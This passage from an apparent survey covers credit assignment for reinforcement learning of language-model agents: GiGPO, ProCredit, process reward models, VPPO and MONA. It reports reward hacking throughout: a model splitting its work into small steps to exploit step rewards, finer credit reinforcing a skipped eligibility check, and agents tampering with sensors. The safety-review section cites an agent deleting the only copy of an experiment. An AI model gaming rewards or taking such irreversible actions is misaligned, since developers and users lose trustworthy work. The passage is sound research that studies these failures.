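Attempts at one task often pass through the same situation, such as the same page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used these overlaps to compare steps without running anything extra. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a group of attempts and compute each one's advantage over the group, $A^E$, as in GRPO.
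2. Collect all the steps, from any attempt, that the agent took in the same state of the environment.
3. Give each of these steps a return $\gamma^{T-t}R$, where $R$ is the final reward, $T - t$ is the number of steps left and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1.
4. Subtract the average return of the steps taken in that state, and optionally divide by their standard deviation. This gives the step's own advantage, $A^S$.
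5. Train on $A^E + \omega A^S$. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

In the refund task, attempts A, B and D all reach step 5 with a correct refund of $40 ready to issue. If we leave out the discount and the division, their rewards of 1, 1 and 0 average 2/3, so the single payments in A and B get +1/3 and D's double payment gets −2/3. GiGPO therefore puts the penalty on the step where D made its mistake. At step 3, though, all four attempts are in the same situation, so GiGPO makes the same comparison as GRPO and again scores skipping the check above doing it.

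The extra calculation added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, more than 65% of states recurred. If no state recurs, the method reduces to GRPO. If every attempt fails, all the returns are zero and the comparison gives no information.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how much weight to give the step advantage. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85.9% on ALFWorld with only the whole-trajectory advantage, 84.6% with only the step advantage, and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture of the two. Giving the step advantage more weight where the model's response was more surprising raised this to 96.9%, but shuffling those weights among the steps lowered it to 88.5%. The 96.9% comes from one training run, at the checkpoint that did best on validation. Its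 lead over the fixed mixture is therefore less certain than the benefit of combining the two signals.

### Reading step scores from a trained model

A developer can also train a model to predict the outcome in such a way that its prediction splits into step scores. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) does this by giving the predicted reward the same form as in DPO:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

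Here $\pi_\phi$ is the scoring model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. Each step's score, called an *implicit process reward*, is the sum of the terms for its tokens. Outcome labels are enough to train the scoring model, and on mathematics problems, adding step labels from another dataset did not improve results further.

During reinforcement learning, the scoring model can keep learning from new outcome labels, as in PRIME, a method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents. It alternates between updating the scoring model and updating the agent, and combines the step advantages with an ordinary advantage from the outcome. When an algorithm adds up imperfect step scores over the rest of a trajectory, their errors add up too, and the model can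 learn to produce steps that score too high. The survey describes this risk for process rewards in general.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, showed that ordinary reinforcement learning already leaves a usable pair of models behind. Suppose training finds the model $\pi^*$ that best balances reward against drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each state, that model multiplies the reference probability of an action by $e^{A^*(s,a)/\beta}$, where $A^*$ is the action's advantage under the same balance. Rearranging gives

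$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

If training raised the probability of looking up the delivery date from 20% to 60%, the lookup's advantage is $\beta \log 3$, or about $1.1\beta$. Oh and colleagues call this the *progress advantage*. They proved that the formula holds even when users or tools respond unpredictably, although the ratio then no longer gives the exact reward.

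Oh and colleagues used the score to select and monitor finished trajectories, not for training, so there is no comparison with GRPO. Choosing the best of eight trajectories by this score raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from an average of 54.7% to 62.1% over four agent benchmarks. The derivation assumes that the trained model is close to the optimum of its training objective, which they acknowledge is hard to check for published models.

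### Running the acceptance checks after every turn

Many agent tasks come with several automatic checks on the final state, and nothing prevents a developer from running them earlier. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, ran them after every turn. If $\Phi_t$ is the share of checks that pass after turn $t$, the turn's reward is

$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with $c = 0.5$. One of their examples is a request to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two other alarms, which has three checks. An attempt that moves the alarm but switches off only one of the others fails. Under GRPO it gets the same reward as an attempt that only reads the list of alarms. ProCredit gives each of its two useful turns a reward of 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

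The method uses these rewards twice. It adds them to the outcome $R$ and applies GRPO's formula to the totals, so a failure that got further ranks above one that didn't. It then adds an advantage for each turn:

$$A_t^{\text{turn}} = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1}) - \text{average over all turns in the group}$$

Each turn's credit is the outcome plus the progress made from that turn onward, minus the average. A turn that makes progress $r_t$ therefore gets exactly $r_t$ more credit than the next turn. A turn that changes nothing, such as reading a list, gets the same credit as the next turn.

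Ma and colleagues also tested which parts of a trajectory should get the credit. On AppWorld, an environment of simulated apps, they trained a version that added the final progress to each trajectory's score but still gave every turn the same advantage. This version did slightly worse than GRPO for the smallest of three models and slightly better for the other two. Crediting individual turns improved on it by 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. So most of the benefit came from crediting progress to the turn that made it, rather than from adding progress to the trajectory's score. Dividing credit further, by spreading a turn's reward over its tokens, lowered success for the two smaller models and made almost no difference for the largest.

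The same experiments suggest that GiGPO's discount can hurt performance. With a discount of 0.95, an early step gets less credit in a long attempt than in a short one, so the model learns to take fewer turns. Adding this discount to ProCredit lowered its score by about 3, 10 and 13 points at the three model sizes, mostly on medium and hard tasks. GiGPO with its usual discount scored below GRPO for the two larger models, even though it had access to the same progress rewards.

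Progress can also distinguish between attempts when all of them fail. About 55% of the all-fail groups for the 4-billion-parameter model contained differences in progress, as did 39% for the 9-billion-parameter model. This requires enough checks that pass at different times. With only one or two checks, the method becomes much like GRPO.

Ma and colleagues include only checks that fail at the start of the task. A check that other customers' orders remain untouched would pass from the start, so it wouldn't count towards progress. The final outcome could still penalise an agent that altered one of those orders, but the turn in which it did so would get no negative reward of its own.

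### Letting the model locate its own errors

Restarts give little information when success is very rare. Yang and colleagues worked with 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuations succeeded 0.07% of the time, whether they started just before or just after the first error. If ten continuations were run from each point, almost always all of them would fail and the estimated advantage would be zero.

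Their method, intervention training (InT), uses a reference solution instead:

1. Give the model its failed attempt and a written solution to the problem.
2. Ask it to check each step and identify the first error.
3. Have it write one replacement step, and discard any replacement that contains the final answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the original attempt up to the error, followed by the replacement.
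5. Continue with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Continuing from the replacement step raised the success rate to 1.56%, and the number of problems with at least one success rose from 29 to 80. Without the reference solution, the success rate was only 0.17%, so the model relied heavily on having a correct answer to compare with. After both stages of training, the model did nearly 14% better than the original on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. That gain includes the effect of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the corrections added.

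Many agent tasks have no reference solution. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents diagnose their own attempts without one, using several safeguards. Each diagnosis must give a type of error from a fixed list, the step where the error occurred, and an exact quote from that step. A program rejects the diagnosis if the quote doesn't appear in the step.

The diagnoses locate the errors, but outcomes determine what each type costs. A regression compares passing and failing attempts at the same task and assigns higher prices to error types that go with failure. If $h_t$ is the total price of the errors at step $t$ and $P$ is the attempt's total penalty, the step loses

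$$\delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

A cap on $P$ keeps a flawed success ranked above a failure. The model also gets no training reward for its diagnoses, so it has no direct incentive to report fewer errors.

The quote check confirms only that the quoted text exists, not that it is a mistake. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to write diagnoses by imitating GPT-5.6 Sol. After that stage, its reports had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.56, so about a fifth of the errors it reported were not real errors, and it missed nearly half of the real ones. It placed the main error within two steps of the right position 48% of the time, short of the researchers' target of 60%.

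Zhu and colleagues also had a separate AI judge mark the decisive error in 300 failed attempts from training. In 82 of them, the step that FAULT penalised most was the exact step the judge had marked, compared with 21 for GiGPO. FAULT's largest penalty still fell on a different step in almost three quarters of the attempts.

### Gains over whole-trajectory GRPO

The table compares success rates within each study. For the search questions, it gives the share of exactly correct answers.

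| Study | Task | Model | GRPO | With step credit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8% | 86.1% | +13.3 |
| Feng and colleagues | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 90.2% | +12.6 |
| Feng and colleagues | WebShop, a simulated store | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8% | 67.4% | +10.6 |
| Feng and colleagues | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 75.2% | +9.1 |
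| Ma and colleagues | AppWorld | Qwen3.5-4B | 66.3% | 71.5% | +5.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | AppWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 78.2% | +5.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B | 75.0% | 78.7% | +3.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | 71.6% | 91.0% | +19.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Search questions | Qwen3-4B | 45.7% | 43.8% | −1.9 |

In the last two rows, both methods started from the model that had already learned to write diagnoses. When GRPO started from the original model, it reached only 49.3% on ALFWorld, so more than half of FAULT's 41.7-point lead over that run came from the initial fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues call even the comparison from the same starting model an imperfect control.

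The search tasks allowed at most four steps, compared with 30 for ALFWorld in that study. A smaller gain on short tasks would make sense if the benefit comes from removing the noise that the other steps add.

The strength of the baseline matters as much as the choice of method. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with only whole-trajectory credit reached 85.9% on ALFWorld. The same model trained with GRPO reached 72.8% in Feng and colleagues' study. The two studies trained for different lengths of time and chose which checkpoint to report in different ways, and those differences changed the score by about as much as GiGPO's whole gain.

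For the largest model on AppWorld, ProCredit's gain over RLOO, another algorithm that gives each trajectory one advantage, shrinks to 0.2 points (78.7% against 78.5%). Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, so progress adds less information. ProCredit also beat GRPO by 2 to 4 points on ToolSandbox, a second tool-use environment, though that test had only 21 tasks.

### How finer credit can strengthen a shortcut

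All of these methods take the outcome label as given and are meant to identify the steps that made a good label more likely. Those steps can include forbidden ones.

Suppose every customer in the refund training tasks is eligible and the date lookup is slow, so some attempts that check the date run out of time. Attempts that check the date pass 50% of the time, and attempts that skip the check pass 70% of the time. The model skips the check in a quarter of attempts, so before step 3 its chance of passing is 55%. The table shows the credit for one successful attempt that skips the check, first from restarts with enough continuations for accurate estimates, and then from GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

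| Step | Chance of passing, before → after | Credit from restarts | Credit from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the order | 55% → 55% | 0 | +0.45 |
| 2. Read the policy | 55% → 55% | 0 | +0.45 |
| 3. Skip the eligibility check | 55% → 70% | +0.15 | +0.45 |
| 4. Work out the amount | 70% → 80% | +0.10 | +0.45 |
| 5. Issue the refund once | 80% → 100% | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| 6. Tell the customer | 100% → 100% | 0 | +0.45 |

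Under GRPO, the shortcut gets a sixth of the attempt's credit. With restarts it gets a third, more than the step that correctly worked out the amount. If the agent had then paid twice and failed, GRPO would have given every step −0.55, including the shortcut. Restarts would have given the double payment −0.80 and the shortcut still +0.15.

Averaged over many attempts, the shortcut's credit is +0.15 under both methods. But under GRPO the credit varies widely between attempts, because 30% of the attempts that skip the check fail for other reasons and GRPO penalizes the shortcut for those failures too. Using ten continuations per point reduces the standard deviation of the credit from about 0.46 to 0.21, so one attempt is as informative about the shortcut as 4.6 attempts under GRPO. With less noise, the model learns the shortcut more reliably, as it would a good habit.

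The other methods have the same problem. GiGPO scores skipping the check above making it whenever both occur in the same situation. Implicit process rewards and the progress advantage give the shortcut a positive score once outcomes or training have favoured it. ProCredit's checks don't count the lookup as progress, because reading a date doesn't change the database. InT reviews only failed attempts, so it would never examine this one. FAULT might correctly identify the skipped check, but its regression sets the penalty for an error type to zero when that type isn't associated with failure.

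Finer credit helps the developer once the label reflects the rule. Suppose the training tasks include a customer who isn't eligible. If the agent skips the check and pays, none of ten continuations will succeed, compared with about five in ten after a lookup. The developer can clearly see that difference by restarting a single attempt, instead of running the thousands of attempts that whole-trajectory labels needed in the earlier calculation.

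The estimates can also help a developer find a gap in the label before training on it. A reviewer can sort the steps of successful attempts by estimated credit and read those at the top. In the table above, the skipped check would rank second, after the payment.

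## Labelling the steps directly

A reviewer who reads attempt B can mark the skipped eligibility check as wrong even though the customer got the right refund. Methods that divide an outcome among the steps can't do this, because the outcome was a pass. Step labels can show where an attempt went wrong and capture conduct that the result doesn't reveal, so in principle they fix both faults of a whole-trajectory label.

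Whether they do so in practice depends on what the labeller counts as a bad step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), people marked the first step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labellers also rejected unreasonable steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent's step as an error only if it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. A reviewer who rejects unreasonable steps would probably reject B's assumption about the delivery date. Under Rahman and colleagues' definition the same step is acceptable, because paying this customer without a check still completed the task. A step label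 can therefore leave out the unchecked assumption, just as an outcome label can.

### People, repeated continuation and AI judges

Uesato and colleagues showed labellers a reference solution beside the model's attempt and asked them to mark only the first major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct and every later one as incorrect, so 1,560 solutions gave 9,856 step labels. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the right final answer but no worked solution, to avoid favouring one method. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and, in the main phase, stopped at the first negative one. To join that phase, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions.

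Repeated continuation labels steps without annotators. The developer runs $K$ continuations from each step, as in VinePPO. A soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise.

An AI judge can also read the steps and label them as a person would. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes many combinations of these approaches. In some, formal verification software supplies the labels, and in others people review only the steps whose automatic labels are uncertain.

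Developers usually train a process reward model on the labels, meaning a model that scores individual steps. It reads the task and the steps so far and outputs a probability $r_t$ that step $t$ is correct. If $y_t$ is the label, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \big[ y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \big]$$

The scores can then rank finished attempts, guide the choice of the next step while the model is still working, or serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Ranking requires one number per attempt, which Lightman and colleagues got by multiplying the step probabilities. The product estimates the chance that every step is correct, but it puts long solutions at a disadvantage. If each step scores 0.98, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a fifty-step solution scores 0.36.

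### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter model to compare the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a trained scorer. People then checked the reasoning in a sample of 200 correct answers per model.

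| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | scorer trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | scorer trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
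| Imitating human-written solutions | scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The models trained on final answers gave almost as many right answers as the ones that imitated people, but more of those answers had flawed reasoning (19.8% versus 11.4%). The size of that difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters saw would lower the rates to 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting every error that at least one rater saw would raise them to 31.7% and 18.0%.

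The largest differences in the table come from human-written solutions, which are demonstrations rather than labels of the model's own steps. The last two rows compare step labels with outcome labels directly, and the difference is small. This is probably because, as Uesato and colleagues found, the scorer trained on outcomes agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the scorer than working out the final answer. When they used an outcome-trained scorer in place of raw final answers during reinforcement learning, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

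They warned against expecting the same result in other domains. In mathematics, an unsound step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a scorer trained on outcomes can learn a good deal about steps. But an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users, and a scorer trained on those ratings would learn to give the manipulation high scores.

### PRM800K

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, and published them as PRM800K. They fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions only to set out its work in steps, and didn't train it with reinforcement learning. They trained scorers and tested how often each one picked a solution with the right answer from 1,860 solutions per problem. The scorer trained on step labels did so for 78.2% of 500 test problems. A scorer trained on outcomes did only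 slightly better than a majority vote.

That comparison was uneven. Labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current scorer had rated highly, because these were the most informative, while the outcome scorer learned from a random sample roughly ten times as large. The researchers therefore ran a fairer test in which their large step scorer took the place of the human labellers. They trained small scorers on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

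- whether the final answer was right
- one verdict on the whole solution, which passed only if the large scorer accepted every step
- a label for each step up to the first error

Scorers trained on final answers did worst, those trained on the single verdict did better, and those trained on step labels did best. Final-answer labels reward correct answers reached through faulty steps, and they don't locate errors. The single verdict fixes the first fault and step labels fix both, so each fix helped. The labels came from a model, so the test doesn't show how much either fix would help with human labels.

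The choice of which solutions to label also mattered. When 80% of the labelled solutions were convincing but wrong, the scorer learned as much as it did from about 2.6 times as many randomly chosen solutions.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. They had about 48 times as many labelled solutions as Uesato and colleagues. In their own experiments, a small number of step-labelled solutions worked about as well as a large number of outcome-labelled ones, and step labels worked better when the numbers were equal.

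The difficulty of the problems probably contributed too. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the earliest error. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two are collections of competition problems. Step labels could add little on GSM8K's grade-school problems because a right answer almost always meant sound reasoning, which was less often true on MATH.

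These rates also depend on how strong the model is. On the easiest of these collections, the outcome-trained model in the 2022 study reached 19.8% of its right answers through flawed reasoning.

### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives their reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step scorer is also prone to reward hacking, and the developers would have had to keep retraining it. The rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without an initial round of demonstrations, came only from rules that checked the answer and the format.

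When the developers rewarded the model with a learned helpfulness scorer, the model came to write responses that scored well while its performance on complex reasoning declined. That scorer judged whole responses, so its failure is evidence against learned rewards in general but doesn't show a problem specific to step scores.

Lightman and colleagues report fairly encouraging evidence that process reward models transfer to neighbouring subjects, despite the common objection that they don't transfer. On 234 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, their step-trained scorer picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote. In the three exam subjects other than competition mathematics, the outcome-trained scorer did worse than the vote.

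According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the process reward models first tested on ProcessBench generally failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They often did worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step.

### Repaired mistakes and spoiled steps

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced many of these failures to labels made by repeated continuation. A mistaken step gets a good label if the model later corrects the mistake, and a sound step can get a bad label if the model makes a new mistake after it.

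Suppose a model repairs a certain error in 20% of continuations. With eight continuations, the hard label marks the flawed step as correct with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%. If a problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations from a sound step succeed, the label marks that step as incorrect with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. Increasing the number of continuations to 64 lowers the chance of marking the sound step as incorrect to about 4%, but the label then almost always marks the flawed step as correct.

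Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from eight continuations with human labels from PRM800K. Across the seven models used to write the continuations, the two sets of labels agreed only 61–67% of the time, and the largest model did no better than the smaller ones.

These errors matter only if the label is meant to show whether a step is correct. VinePPO credits a step by how much it changes the chance of success, so a mistake that the model nearly always repairs should receive only a small penalty.

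To fix this, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful continuation and discard it as evidence for a step if later text explicitly corrected that step. For the generator with the worst labels, this raised the F1 score from 0.52 to between 0.69 and 0.71, depending on which language model did the reading. They then retrained the scorer several times, each time replacing labels that differed greatly from its scores.

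The table gives ProcessBench scores from their study. Each score is the harmonic mean of how often a judge finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained on continuation labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Xie and colleagues, corrected labels and retraining | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 |
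| GPT-4o, asked to criticise each step | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, filtered labels and far more data | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

On Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd found the first error in only 14% of the flawed solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that a scorer trained on automatic pseudo-labels located first errors very poorly, and concluded that real step annotations remain particularly important for this task.

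### Rewarding the steps before the first error

A scorer can be useful for finding errors even if its exact scores mean little. In *VPPO*, the method that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, propose, a process reward model reads only the failed attempts and marks the first step whose score falls below 0.8. Before subtracting the group average, the method gives each token a value:

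$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{attempt } i \text{ succeeded} \\ \alpha & \text{attempt } i \text{ failed, and } t \text{ comes before the first error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and all six steps in each of the four refund attempts are equally long, attempt C, which is sound for three steps, averages 0.25, and D, which is sound for four, averages 0.33. The group average is 0.65. The eligibility checks in C and D therefore get −0.15, compared with −0.5 under GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The steps from the error onward get −0.65. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues raise any negative value before the error to zero, which removes the penalty on sound steps.

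The method also gets a training signal from groups in which every attempt fails. If each attempt is sound for the first third of its length, the sound part gets +0.33 and the rest gets −0.17.

VPPO's average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks was 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points higher than GRPO's for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Another method, which averaged the step scores and mixed the average into the outcome reward, scored below GRPO for all three models. Like GRPO, it gave every token in an attempt the same value, and it relied on the exact size of the step scores, which are often biased.

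Liu and colleagues also report that on 8 of 30 competition questions, all 32 of a model's attempts failed but a continuation from one of the sound openings succeeded. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some of the successes might have come from trying more often. The researchers ran 32 continuations from each opening, so a question could get up to about 1,000 further tries.

VPPO uses step labels only on failed attempts. This lets training treat the good and bad steps in a failure differently, but it still rewards bad steps in successful attempts. The skipped check in attempt B, for example, would get +0.35 like every other step, however good the scorer was.

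### Gaming the step scores

The first version of VPPO rewarded everything before the first error, and the model soon learned to exploit this. It had to number its steps, and it began splitting its work into many small ones. Text that would have been part of one large flawed step then counted as several correct steps before the error. Liu and colleagues largely stopped this by not rewarding the last stretch of text before the error, equal in length to the question. They acknowledge that the method still depends on how the model divides its work.

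Human labels can have a similar gap. In an early phase of the PRM800K project, labellers built solutions step by step from the model's suggestions. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made hardly any progress. Rewarding every step without a mistake would encourage such steps, so the labels also need to record whether a step makes progress.

Scorers can also find shortcuts in their own training. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to label agents' steps. They considered rewarding it for the average of the share of sound steps it accepted and the share of bad steps it caught, but a model that accepted every step would then score 0.5 without catching any bad ones. They multiplied the two shares instead, so accepting every step scores zero.

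Rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can also teach it to write what scores well, which makes the reasoning a less faithful record of how it reached its answer.

### Step rewards in a very small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. Their process reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

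| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems | Valid reasoning in 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

The process reward gave the best accuracy but the worst reasoning by the study's own measurements, although the abstract claims better reasoning for this version. This version's solutions also deviated most from the reference length. With only 45 problems, 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 valid solutions, so the difference could be due to chance. The drop from 60% to 22% when the outcome is removed from the reward is harder to attribute to chance.

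GRPO turned each of these rewards into one advantage for the whole solution. The experiment therefore shows that a more informative label can help a small model, but it doesn't test whether telling the model which step was wrong helps.

### Tool use and recovery from mistakes

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared step and outcome labels for an agent that chains searches, calculations and other tools. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter scorers on labels from GPT-4o and had each scorer choose the best of 30 attempts at each of 485 tasks. With an untrained agent, the step-trained scorer chose a correct answer 42.65% of the time and the outcome-trained scorer 23.89%. After the agent had learned from good examples, the step-trained scorer reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome-trained scorer.

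The result depended heavily on how the step scores were combined. Judging each attempt by its highest-scoring step gave the 60.25%. Using the lowest score gave 23.68%, the average 25.74% and the product 23.06%, all far below the outcome-trained scorer's result. In the study by Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, using the lowest score instead of the product changed accuracy by less than a point.

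An agent can search for the wrong thing, notice, and search again. Nath and colleagues found that judging an attempt by its lowest or average step score penalised such recoveries. The highest step score was a better sign of success because it usually came from a late step. But a scorer that relies mainly on a late, successful step is close to an outcome scorer, and it would accept attempt B, whose last steps were all correct. The comparison also favours step labels somewhat, because the researchers tried several versions of the step-trained scorer and reported the best.

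Finer labels weren't always better. Scorers trained on whole steps, including the tool's reply, did best. Labelling the agent's thought, choice of tool and tool input separately, without the reply, lowered accuracy from 60.25% to 45.70%.

### Finding the first mistake in long runs

Rahman and colleagues tested whether AI judges could label the steps of agents working on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. Two people marked the first mistake in each trajectory, judging each decision by what the agent knew at the time. The resulting benchmark, TRAVERSE, has 1,423 trajectories.

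| Task | Best judge for locating the mistake | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% |
| Terminal use | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Bioinformatics | GPT-5.5 | 63.2% | 79.0% |

The bioinformatics runs averaged about 10 steps, compared with about 30 for the others. Newer judges may do better, but a label that misses the mistake by three steps would penalise sound work and reward the error.

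The judges were only slightly better at recognising failed runs than a judge that called every run a failure. Their F1 scores were at most 69.9 for software and 88.2 for terminal tasks. Calling every run a failure would score 67.5 and 85.7, because so many of the runs in the benchmark failed. On long runs, then, the judges' whole-trajectory verdicts were not much more trustworthy than their step labels.

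Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Scout, on 1,904 human-labelled trajectories. It located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, and it also worked on the bioinformatics tasks, which it hadn't seen in training. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers didn't use Scout's labels to train an agent, so its value as a source of rewards is unknown.

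Their definition of an error also excluded some of the worst steps, which a separate safety review covered. That review found 65 unsafe actions. Three quarters of them were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that solved their task. One agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. A developer who wants step labels to discourage such actions has to count them as errors.

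### Turns that only make sense in the whole conversation

A step can look poor by itself and still be right for the task. Suppose a customer demands a refund, and one agent asks for the order number while another promises the money. A rater who compares only these two replies may prefer the promise. After reading both conversations to the end, the rater may prefer the question, because the second agent had to withdraw its promise when the customer turned out to be ineligible.

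Shani and colleagues (2024) therefore developed methods for learning from preferences between whole conversations instead of single turns. Comparing whole conversations captures the value of a good question but makes it hard again to tell which turn deserved the credit. Labelling turns separately avoids that problem only if the rater can judge where each turn is likely to lead.

### Approving steps on foresight alone

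*MONA* (2025) makes that foresight the basis of training. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to take the action at step $t$ that leads to the largest sum of rewards from then on. Under MONA it learns to maximise only

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training passes no later reward back to an earlier step.

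Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for writing easy tests, because the program then passes them. Under MONA, the overseer judges the tests when the agent writes them, and passing them later adds nothing to the reward for writing them. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to write easy tests only if the overseer approves of them.

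The experiments included two-step tasks for language models and a grid world in which an agent could tamper with a sensor. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step hacks, and MONA prevented them even though the overseer couldn't detect them.

Uesato and colleagues had made a similar argument about an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If the reward is total satisfaction, the assistant can gain by steering people towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. Having people rate each action separately removes this incentive, because a later change in their wishes doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. The incentive returns if the rater waits to see the result, or if the label comes from repeatedly continuing the trajectory from that step, because the step's reward then depends on the outcome.

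MONA still allows steps that merely look good to the overseer, but the paper argues that a hack confined to one step is easier to address than one spread over many.

But an agent trained on step labels can learn only strategies whose value the overseer recognises in advance. If the overseer's estimates were perfect, they would equal the optimal advantage, and choosing the best-rated action at each step would give the best possible behaviour. Every error in the estimates worsens performance, and good results can't correct it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design. A program can measure a finished layout's area and power use, but only an expert who already knew how to design a good layout could approve each placement. The refund agent is a much easier case, because anyone who knows the shop's rule can approve the date lookup before finding out whether the customer is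 eligible.

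## Putting process checks inside the single label

A developer who knows that the date lookup matters can use that knowledge without labeling every step. A program can search the finished trajectory for the lookup and lower the attempt's single score if the lookup is missing. The label still covers the whole trajectory, but it now depends on the steps as well as the outcome. This can fix a label that leaves out something important, though it doesn't identify which step was at fault for the training algorithm.

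### Gate, penalty and rubric

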